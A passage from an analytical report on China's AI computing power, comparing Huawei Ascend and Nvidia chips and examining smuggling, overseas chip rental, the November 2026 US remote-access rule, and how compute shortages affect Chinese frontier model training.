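|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 2023 | 2 | – | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 5 | 13.5 | 279 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 GB | 19–22 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | Mid-2027 | 2 | 8 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |
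| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s |

Tom's Hardware lists the H200's eight-bit speed as 4 petaflops, but that figure assumes a mode that skips some of the arithmetic. Without that mode, the H200 reaches about 2 petaflops, so the 960DT should match it a little over three years after the H200's release. The 980 will still have less than half the eight-bit speed of Nvidia's Rubin, which is three years older.

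The earlier launch of the 960DT narrows a widely reported gap. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's lead in four-bit speed per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times by 2027. The 17.5 figure compares Nvidia's Rubin with the Ascend 950. Rubin is about 9 times as fast as the 960DT.

However, a faster chip doesn't necessarily increase the total computing power Huawei can produce. The 960DT has three times as much memory as the 96 GB version of the 950DT but only twice the arithmetic speed. If HBM supply still limits production, making 960DTs instead of that version would reduce the total by a third.

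Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September that the company lacked the capacity to meet demand even in China and so had no plans for a full expansion abroad. Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre* says he expects many Chinese developers to start training models on Huawei's 950DT chip in 2027. According to The Straits Times, DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei has raised the chip's price by 60%, citing a shortage of components.

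### Memory bandwidth

Measuring Chinese chips in H100-equivalents understates their performance on work that depends on memory. AP's *Nvidia’s AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that analysts see the Ascend 950 series as roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures. The 950DT has half the H200's arithmetic speed but 83% of its memory bandwidth, so its performance may be much closer to the H200's when generating text.

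Huawei's total production is also closer to Nvidia's in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 has a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, so Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million Ascend chips is equivalent in bandwidth to about 1.15 million H100s. That is some 5.5% of Nvidia's output, compared with less than 4% for arithmetic. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its total bandwidth would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

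At the prices Epoch AI assumes, Huawei's 950DT and Nvidia's B300 offer the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. If the $20,000 assumed for the 950DT predates Huawei's price rise, the B300 is ahead on both.

### Clusters of thousands of chips

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 accelerators so that each can send data to any other at 900 GB per second. Data moves nine times slower between Nvidia racks. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, and any two can exchange data at about 400 GB per second, even in different racks. Huawei's new Atlas 950 SuperPoD links 8,192 chips.

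At that size, Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. The SuperPoD has 64 chips per rack, 16 racks per pod and eight pods. Huawei advertises a speed of about 1 TB per second in each direction, which applies to a chip's own link to the network. Data for a distant chip also has to pass through several shared links, any of which may be congested.

The design suits models made up of many "experts", small sub-networks of which only a few process each token. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips leaves fewer on each chip, and most messages between chips are tiny. Epoch AI considers such systems Huawei's strongest area but finds too little evidence from real use to conclude that they make up for the weaker chips.

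Huawei's own evidence comes from a simulation. In *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026), the company claims that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in clusters of ordinary servers, and that SuperPoDs raise utilisation 2.75-fold in a cluster of 100,000 chips. If communication took 40% of the time, eliminating all of it would make training only 1.67 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6). For a 2.75-fold gain, communication would have to take at least 64% of the time, or SuperPoDs would also have to save time in other ways.

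Building larger systems doesn't increase the supply of chips. A full SuperPoD has about the same peak four-bit speed as 17 of Nvidia's B300 racks. The Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects to be produced in 2026 would fill about 130 SuperPoDs. Huawei says its largest clusters can support a million processors, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. A cluster of that size would use two-thirds of the expected 2026 production.

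Connecting so many weak chips also takes more electricity for the same work. Tom's Hardware expects this to hurt sales abroad, where customers can buy from Nvidia or AMD. The extra electricity use should matter less in China, which, according to McGuire, generates at least as much electricity as the United States.

### Software

Poor software can waste much of a chip's speed. In one test that Epoch AI cites, switching the program used to run models let the same Nvidia rack produce nearly five times as much text per chip. Nvidia has spent years improving its programming platform, CUDA, with leading AI developers. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much harder to use.

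According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. Epoch AI's conversion implies 79%. At 60%, the 430,000 910Cs expected in 2026 would equal 258,000 H100s instead of 340,000.

Huawei is trying to close this gap. It has published much of CANN's code, and the Ascend 950 supports a programming style similar to CUDA's. Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips have a strong reason to find and fix CANN's faults. But Huawei reported only 5,270 monthly active developers in September, and Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

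### Market share and total supply

In December 2025, TrendForce's *China’s CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025) predicted that domestic designs would take about 50% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. By August 2026, the firm's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) put the figure at nearly 90%.

TrendForce barely changed its view of Chinese production, however. Let 100 stand for the whole market in 2025. In December it expected the market to grow by more than 60%, so a 50% share would have meant about 80 units of Chinese chips. In August, according to Tom's Hardware, it expected shipments of Chinese chips to grow by 83% from a 45% share:

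45 × 1.83 ≈ 82.

If these 82 units make up 90% of the market, the total market is about 91 units, smaller than in 2025. If TrendForce measured the market the same way both times, almost all of the increase in China's share came from removing foreign chips from the forecast.

IDC's count for the first half of 2026 includes less powerful accelerators and shows a smaller change. Chinese companies had about 64% of shipments, up from 41% in 2025, according to 世界新聞網's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%*. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44%, or about 530,000 chips, from a year earlier. Total shipments rose by about 5%, so most of the extra Chinese accelerators replaced Nvidia chips.

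The effect on computing power depends on which Nvidia chips disappeared, and IDC did not specify the models. If most were H20s, which have about a sixth of the H200's arithmetic power, the extra Ascends more than made up for the lost arithmetic power. But the H20's memory is as fast as the 950DT's, so China may have ended up with less memory bandwidth.

IDC estimates Nvidia's remaining share at 34%, the brokerage Bernstein at 8%, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at zero. Bernstein counts only legal sales, while IDC's figure may include smuggled chips.

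Bernstein estimates that Chinese chips will cover 39% of the country's demand in 2026, although they make up about 56% of the market, according to 莊 in *《經濟學人》輝達中國市占跌至8%！華為AI晶片奪半壁江山、出口管制改寫市場*. These figures imply that about 30% of demand goes unmet. Bernstein expects domestic supply to exceed demand by 2028.

### Whether export controls speed self-sufficiency

In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Castro (2026), the president of ITIF, argues that the controls have helped China build its own industry. He notes that Chinese AI companies relied overwhelmingly on American technology five years ago. Uncertainty about future supplies then pushed them towards Huawei, which used the extra business to expand its research and production. He accepts that the controls have caused delays and left Chinese companies with worse chips, but he expects a stronger competitor in the long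 run.

McGuire draws the opposite conclusion from Huawei's low output. He thinks the controls are working because they keep SMIC on an old process and prevent Huawei from making up for weak chips with large numbers of them. He notes that Huawei's main chip of 2026 is less powerful than its predecessor, which he thinks may be a sign of trouble at SMIC.

The two arguments are partly about different controls, and a government could impose either kind without the other. Restrictions on finished accelerators give Chinese designers customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia, while restrictions on HBM and chip-making equipment limit how many accelerators those designers can make.

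In 2026, production limits constrain Huawei's output more than demand does. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so if Nvidia loses another customer, Ascend prices will rise before output does. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies for about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2025, but Huawei finished only about 800,000 because it lacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This is strong evidence that the restrictions on memory have held output down.

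Castro's argument is stronger over a longer period. Higher prices and guaranteed customers give Huawei more money to invest in factories, memory and software. UBS expects Chinese designers to ship more than 10 million accelerators in 2030, nearly six times as many as in 2025. But Chinese policy also contributes to this growth, alongside US controls. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that China has in effect blocked imports of the H200, which Washington has approved for sale, to encourage companies to buy domestic chips. Beijing might have protected Huawei this way even without American restrictions.

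China could also become self-sufficient without matching American output. Bernstein forecasts that Chinese factories will meet all domestic demand in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia that year. Both forecasts could be right if Chinese companies plan to buy far less computing power than American ones. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were already spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors in 2025, and he attributes the difference mainly to China's shortage of chips.

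## Access to foreign accelerators: purchase, smuggling and rental abroad

At the end of 2026, chips from Chinese factories provide less than 40% of the AI computing power available to Chinese developers. The rest comes from foreign chips, nearly all American-designed, that Chinese companies bought legally, bought from smugglers or rent in data centres abroad. In November 2026 the US government restricted rental, the source that analysts had expected to grow fastest.

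### Computing power by source

The most detailed breakdown is an October 2026 analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls. It adds up Chinese production, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented capacity in H100-equivalents. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) lists the figures.

| Source | End of 2026 | Share | End of 2027 (forecast) |
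|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese production | 1.7 million | 38% | 3.0 million |
| Rental abroad | 1.0 million | 22% | 2.8 million |
| Smuggling | 1.0 million | 22% | 3.0 million, including legal imports |
| Legal imports | 0.85 million | 18% | Included with smuggling |
| Total | 4.6 million | 100% | 8.8 million |

The shares come from rounded figures. Hindustan Times gives IFP's own shares as nearly a quarter for rental and a fifth for smuggling. Before the new US rule, IFP forecast that American designs would provide about 65% of the total in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

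Even the 38% overstates China's independence, because many of Huawei's accelerators contain logic dies from TSMC or memory from Samsung.

Other estimates of the total differ widely. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents by counting chips, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion ChinaTalk analysis reached almost the same number from the computing work that Chinese AI companies need to do. The two analysts compared results only after finishing, but the second admitted to more guesswork and warned that their errors might have cancelled out.

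By November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* had used a new model to estimate that rental made up about a fifth of the total, with 1.2 million H100-equivalents rented in large clusters alone. This implies a total of around 6 million. Some of the increase since April is real growth, but the gap between 6 million and IFP's 4.6 million comes from different methods.

Rental matters more for training than its share of China's total computing power suggests, because training a leading model takes thousands of connected chips, and rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk estimates that rental provides a third of China's computing power in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. Those laboratories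 could only have rented or smuggled the chips.

### Buying the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the 2023 export limits. More than a million H20s reached China in 2024, and Chinese companies ordered another 1.3 million in April 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher US export controls on H20 chips were overdue* (2025). A million H20s can do only as much arithmetic as about 170,000 H100s, but their fast memory makes them good at generating text.

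The US government stopped those orders by requiring a licence. In August 2025 it approved sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip, the MI308, in return for 15% of the proceeds. But the Chinese government raised security concerns about the H20 and in effect blacklisted another Nvidia chip made for China, the Congressional Research Service reported that September.

### Why China turned down the H200

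In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China. In January 2026 BIS, the agency that runs the export controls, began considering licence applications case by case. Sellers must show that the sales won't leave American customers short of chips, and the chips must pass independent testing in the United States.

In March the Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the rule could allow up to a million H200 chips. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so a million would roughly equal China's own production in 2026, which IFP put at about 986,000 H100-equivalents in October. IFP's March comparison, which put the million chips at about four times the computing power China could manufacture that year, is out of date.

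Few if any H200s seem to have reached Chinese data centres through US-approved sales. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that by June the United States had approved sales to some companies, but the Chinese authorities had not let them buy. Reports in August said that China might relent, but TrendForce still found shipments highly uncertain. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Many H200s are said to be in Hong Kong, and China could let them in gradually to ease the shortage, according to Hindustan Times.

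Chinese developers want foreign accelerators, and Huawei can't make enough Ascends to replace them. A million H200s would raise China's total by more than a fifth.

The Chinese government has reasons to accept that drawback. Developers who could buy the H200 freely would have less reason to buy Huawei's chips or help improve the software for them. American policy on the H20 also changed twice within five months, so a company that built its plans around the H200 could lose its supply too.

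Memory may also influence China's position on H200 imports. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2025 that China was reportedly pressing the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei could finish more of its own accelerators with imported HBM, but they would have to compete with any H200s that China imported.

Chinese industrial policy also favours domestic chips. Regulators have told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. James (2026) reports in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that a draft plan for a $295 billion national network of AI data centres would use 80% domestic chips.

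Chinese companies also legally bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The cards are meant for gaming and design and fall just under the export limits. They may account for some of the 678,000 Nvidia accelerators that IDC counted in China in the first half of the year, when the H200 was barely available.

### Nvidia chips already in China

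Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are believed to hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips. According to IFP's figures, Chinese companies have legally imported about 846,000 H100-equivalents in total, so these three must have legally imported fewer than that. This limit excludes any chips they obtained in other ways.

Chinese competition law may have helped them build these stocks. When China's regulator approved an acquisition by Nvidia in 2020, it required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors at a time, according to the Congressional Research Service.

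A stock of accelerators lasts much longer than the stock of foreign HBM that Huawei has been using up. Each memory stack can be used in only one accelerator, but that accelerator can train models for years. However, an H800 from 2023 falls further behind with each new Nvidia generation.

### The scale of smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's computing power at the time. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the low end roughly equals the documented cases, and higher figures depend on inferences about undetected smuggling.

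Trade records offer a partial check on the median estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap on this one route would buy about 107,000 H100s at an assumed $30,000 each, or a sixth of that estimate.

An earlier Center for a New American Security study (CNAS, 2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

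This uncertainty affects the whole breakdown. Smuggling would supply 12% of China's computing power if the true figure for the end of 2026 were 500,000 instead of IFP's one million, and 36% if it were two million.

### How rental worked

In 2023 the United States stopped Chinese companies from ordering advanced chips through their foreign affiliates, and many began renting instead, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. A data-centre operator in Malaysia, for example, could legally buy Nvidia's best chips. A Chinese developer paid for time on them, sent over its software and data, trained a model and brought it back to China, while the chips stayed abroad.

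US law had allowed the sale of remote computing capacity because export controls cover goods, software and technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had advised that the seller was providing a service and sent the customer none of these.

In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because transferring the data online could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers, which would hold about 2,400 chips at the common eight per server.

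Most of the computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad is in South-east Asia, though ByteDance also runs a cluster of Nvidia chips in Norway. According to ChinaTalk, three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. The Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026.

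Estimates of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad vary because cloud companies rarely name their customers. IFP's figures mean that rental adds 28% to the computing power that Chinese companies have at home. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) calculates that rental could add more than 60% if Chinese companies rent even a modest share of American cloud capacity.

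### The rule of November 19, 2026

An earlier US rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have limited Chinese access to foreign cloud services, but the Trump administration dropped it a few months later without enforcing it. The new rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule and replaces it with a narrower control.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre will, or very probably will, give Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing power. The rule also covers access by companies from about 20 other countries, including Russia and Iran, and by foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of them.

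The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. For an H100 doing eight-bit arithmetic, that is about 2,000 × 8 = 16,000, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than five years to perform 10²⁶ operations. If the engineers with the suitcases used H100s, they used about three times as many as the rule now allows without a licence.

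The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work. It also covers chips already installed, so an operator that starts renting them to a Chinese company itself needs a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

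The rule also covers models that a third party trains for Chinese customers, so a company can't avoid it by outsourcing the training, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. For some of them, the deadline is February 17, 2027, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

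The main exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that a website shows its users, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

To reduce smuggling, the rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. Companies based in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipments.

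### Events before the rule

Researchers had been calling for such a rule for about a year. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and US authorities have confirmed that they are conducting a criminal investigation of the company.

Huang stepped down on November 12, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*. BIS released the rule four days later, and Nvidia's board reinstated him about a week after that.

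BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its drafting. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

### Early effects

Some deals fell through before the rule took effect. In early November Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without a decision. According to ChinaTalk, the H200s would have added about as much computing power as Chinese companies rent today.

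Analysts expect data-centre investment in South-east Asia to slow, most of all in Malaysia, which gained most from Chinese demand.

The rule also affects chips that Chinese companies design and foreign foundries make. It ends a procedure that let foundries and packaging companies clear some of these chips without a licence, and TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. ChinaTalk expects the US government to approve most phone chips eventually. If it doesn't, Xiaomi may have to compete with Huawei and Cambricon for SMIC's wafers.

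ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect in months of delay. If Chinese companies reach a given level of computing power in June instead of March, the delay is three months. In ChinaTalk's model, each tenth of China's rented capacity that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month of delay by the end of 2028, so the six-month delay in the article's title would require stopping a little over half. The model's largest uncertainty is how much of that capacity the rule will stop.

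### Possible gaps

The exemption for recommender systems could be large. DayOne, which runs the two biggest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. ByteDance needs a lot of computing power to recommend videos, and the same chips can train a language model, so an inspector would have to check what the chips are running as well as who rents them.

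The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. A company could also rent just under 750 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. Chips split up this way would be of little use for training a large model, but they could run a finished one for users. Middlemen might also lease capacity in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan and hide the real customer.

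Enforcement is also uncertain because BIS will judge applications case by case and has not stated its criteria. It could approve many of them or almost none.

A court might also find that BIS has exceeded its powers. The agency had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it explicit authority over rental, which suggests it once thought it needed a new law. That bill was still before Congress in December 2026, along with others on chip sales and smuggling. Any that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

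### Stocks and yearly supply

A company that buys chips keeps the ones it has if sales are cut off, though it can't add more, while a company that rents them loses the computing power as soon as the lease ends.

IFP's forecast shows how much of the growth in China's computing power depends on foreign supply. The table starts from 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and removes sources one after another.

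| Sources lost in 2027 | Total at the end of 2027 | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 million | +91% |
| All rental | 6.0 million | +30% |
| All rental, new imports and new smuggling | 4.9 million | +7% |

In the last case, China would still have more computing power than a year earlier, and its developers could keep training models of the current size. But Chinese factories would add only 1.3 million H100-equivalents, barely enough to replace the million that companies now rent.

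No one expects a complete cut-off. The middle row is closer to what the new rule could do if BIS refused most licences and enforced the limit strictly.

### Large companies and small laboratories

Suppose a large company owns 50,000 accelerators and rents 10,000, while a start-up owns 5,000 and rents 15,000. If both lose their rented chips, the large company keeps 83% of its computing power and the start-up keeps 25%.

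Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have profitable businesses to pay for replacement chips, and they are first in line for the best Chinese ones. Alibaba can also use T-Head's chips. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai make no profit and must keep releasing new models to attract investors. A long gap between models could leave them without the money to buy chips even when chips become available, according to Hindustan Times.

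A company's exposure depends on where it gets its computing power as well as its size. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba both rely more heavily than others on overseas data centres. DeepSeek is small but may be less exposed than Moonshot, because it plans a large data centre of Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. Companies that only build applications on other developers' models have noticed little change, since few of them train models of their own.

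## How limited computing power affects the training of Chinese frontier models

Chinese developers can get enough computing power for a very large training run, but they have too little for experiments and serving users. Until November 2026 their best models were about six months behind American ones, even though leading American companies had at least ten times as much computing power. Efficient designs and training on the outputs of American models helped keep the gap small, but American companies are now making that kind of training harder.

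### The argument that computing power is the binding constraint

The argument that limited computing power holds back Chinese models has three premises: larger training runs and more experiments produce better models, Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones, and nothing else, such as better methods or more engineers, makes up the difference. If all three are true, only more chips would improve Chinese models.

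Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that computing power is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. But companies with plenty of it can still struggle. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Few companies have more chips than Google, but according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, its Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late in July 2026 because it had missed its performance targets.

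### Computing power at American and Chinese companies

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used at the end of 2025, including research, training and serving users.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
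| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million |

Together, the five companies used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is a third more than the 4.6 million the Institute for Progress estimates all Chinese developers have now, a year later.

OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that pace, it would have reached 2.8 million H100-equivalents by late April 2026, matching ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China that month. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* likewise estimates that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry.

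The gap between individual companies is also large. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported that Lin Junyang, speaking as technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

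### Training compute of individual models

Developers rarely publish how much computing a model took to train, so most comparisons use older models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in early 2025, took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and, more speculatively, that OpenAI's earlier o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. By these estimates, DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some tests with about a tenth of the computing. By April 2026 the gap in training compute between Chinese and American models had grown, though not dramatically.

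A model's size gives a rough estimate for newer models. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, counting only the parameters that the model uses for that token. DeepSeek is training a model with 2 trillion parameters, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026), which cites a Chinese media calculation that such a model needs 50–60 trillion tokens. Suppose it uses 3.7% of its parameters at a time, the share that Tom's Hardware gives for DeepSeek's V4. Then

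training compute = 6 × (74 × 10⁹) × (55 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁵.

V4's estimated training compute is about six times R1's. The share of its parameters that V4 uses is uncertain because reports disagree about the model's size. Tom's Hardware puts it at up to 1 trillion parameters, but *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) puts it at 1.6 trillion. If V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters and still uses 37 billion of them, the compute estimate falls to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

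According to the Chinese calculation, the training would need about 30,000 H100s or 30,000 Ascend 950s, which treats the two chips as equal. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, matching 30,000 H100s would take nearly 60,000 Ascend 950s.

### A training run on 160,000 Huawei chips

DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia shows what Chinese chips could do in principle. Each of its 160,000 Ascend 950DTs can perform 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. At an assumed 30% utilisation, the whole cluster performs

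160,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

| Training run | Operations | Days at 30% utilisation | Days at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 2-trillion-parameter model (rough estimate) | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 6 | 12 |
| Large run | 10²⁶ | 24 | 48 |
| Very large run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 121 | 241 |

DeepSeek also plans a model with 8 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 10²⁶ operations, or 24 days, if it used the same share of its parameters and the same amount of data as the 2-trillion-parameter model. With four times as much data, training would take about 94 days.

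Assuming 30% may be generous. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for the main stage of training on Nvidia's H800, and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Hardware also fails often in a cluster this large, and some of the training may need sixteen-bit arithmetic, which is slower.

Even so, one large training run is feasible, but DeepSeek's cluster would use half of the 950DT chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. DeepSeek also plans to run its models on these chips, according to The Straits Times, so it may not be able to spare them for months of training.

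### Experiments

The final training run, which produces the finished model, is a small part of the work. Developers first test ideas at different scales, generate training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research and development (R&D) computing with the estimated cost of their final runs. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

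| Company | R&D computing | Share on final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai, July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |

OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final training runs, but 41 times as much on everything else. It spent 18 times as much as Z.ai on final runs and 24 times as much on everything else. The shortage therefore affects experiments more than final runs, at least for these two companies. Denain and Wu caution that three companies are too few to draw firm conclusions, and the share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded.

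Only a small part of a cluster's computing power is available for final training runs. In a year, 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at 30% utilisation perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. If DeepSeek used half of these to serve users, as OpenAI did in 2025, and a tenth of the rest for final runs, those runs would get 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations. With the same split and its end-of-2025 computing power, OpenAI would have about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations for final runs, or 22 times as many. To train a larger model, DeepSeek would have to cut back on research or on service to users.

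A company that follows others can skip some experiments, because it already knows which ideas worked. MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs fits this explanation, but Z.ai's share doesn't. Epoch AI notes that certain improvements, such as the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), give larger gains in larger training runs, so a developer with only enough computing power for small tests may underestimate them.

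### Serving users

Chinese companies have also struggled to run their models once trained. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it admitted that the service was very slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. A year later, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and suspended new subscriptions within two days because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Liu, 2026, *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*).

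The shortage of computing power helps explain why many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on other companies' chips, including Nvidia chips that its developer couldn't buy. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, is surprised that the Chinese government allows this. He attributes it mainly to officials underestimating the risks of AI, and partly to the lack of computing power for serving users, according to The Decoder.

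Publishing a model openly attracts more users but reduces its developer's revenue, since other companies can charge for running it. It also lets American laboratories copy any improvements.

### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek has found it much easier to run models on Huawei's Ascend chips than to train them there. It couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips even after Huawei sent engineers to help, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia chips.

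Before releasing V4 in April 2026, DeepSeek gave Huawei early access so that the model would run well on Ascend chips. It did not offer Nvidia or AMD the same access. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek's own service runs on Ascend, but DeepSeek may have trained the model on other chips.

In June the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had post-trained V4 on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, as James reported. Post-training refines a model after the main stage of training. The team adjusted all of V4's parameters, which is a real test of Huawei's software. But DeepSeek had already done the main training, and the cluster had only about 1% of the computing power planned for Inner Mongolia. Feng (2026) notes in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training, which is far more complex than running a finished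 model.

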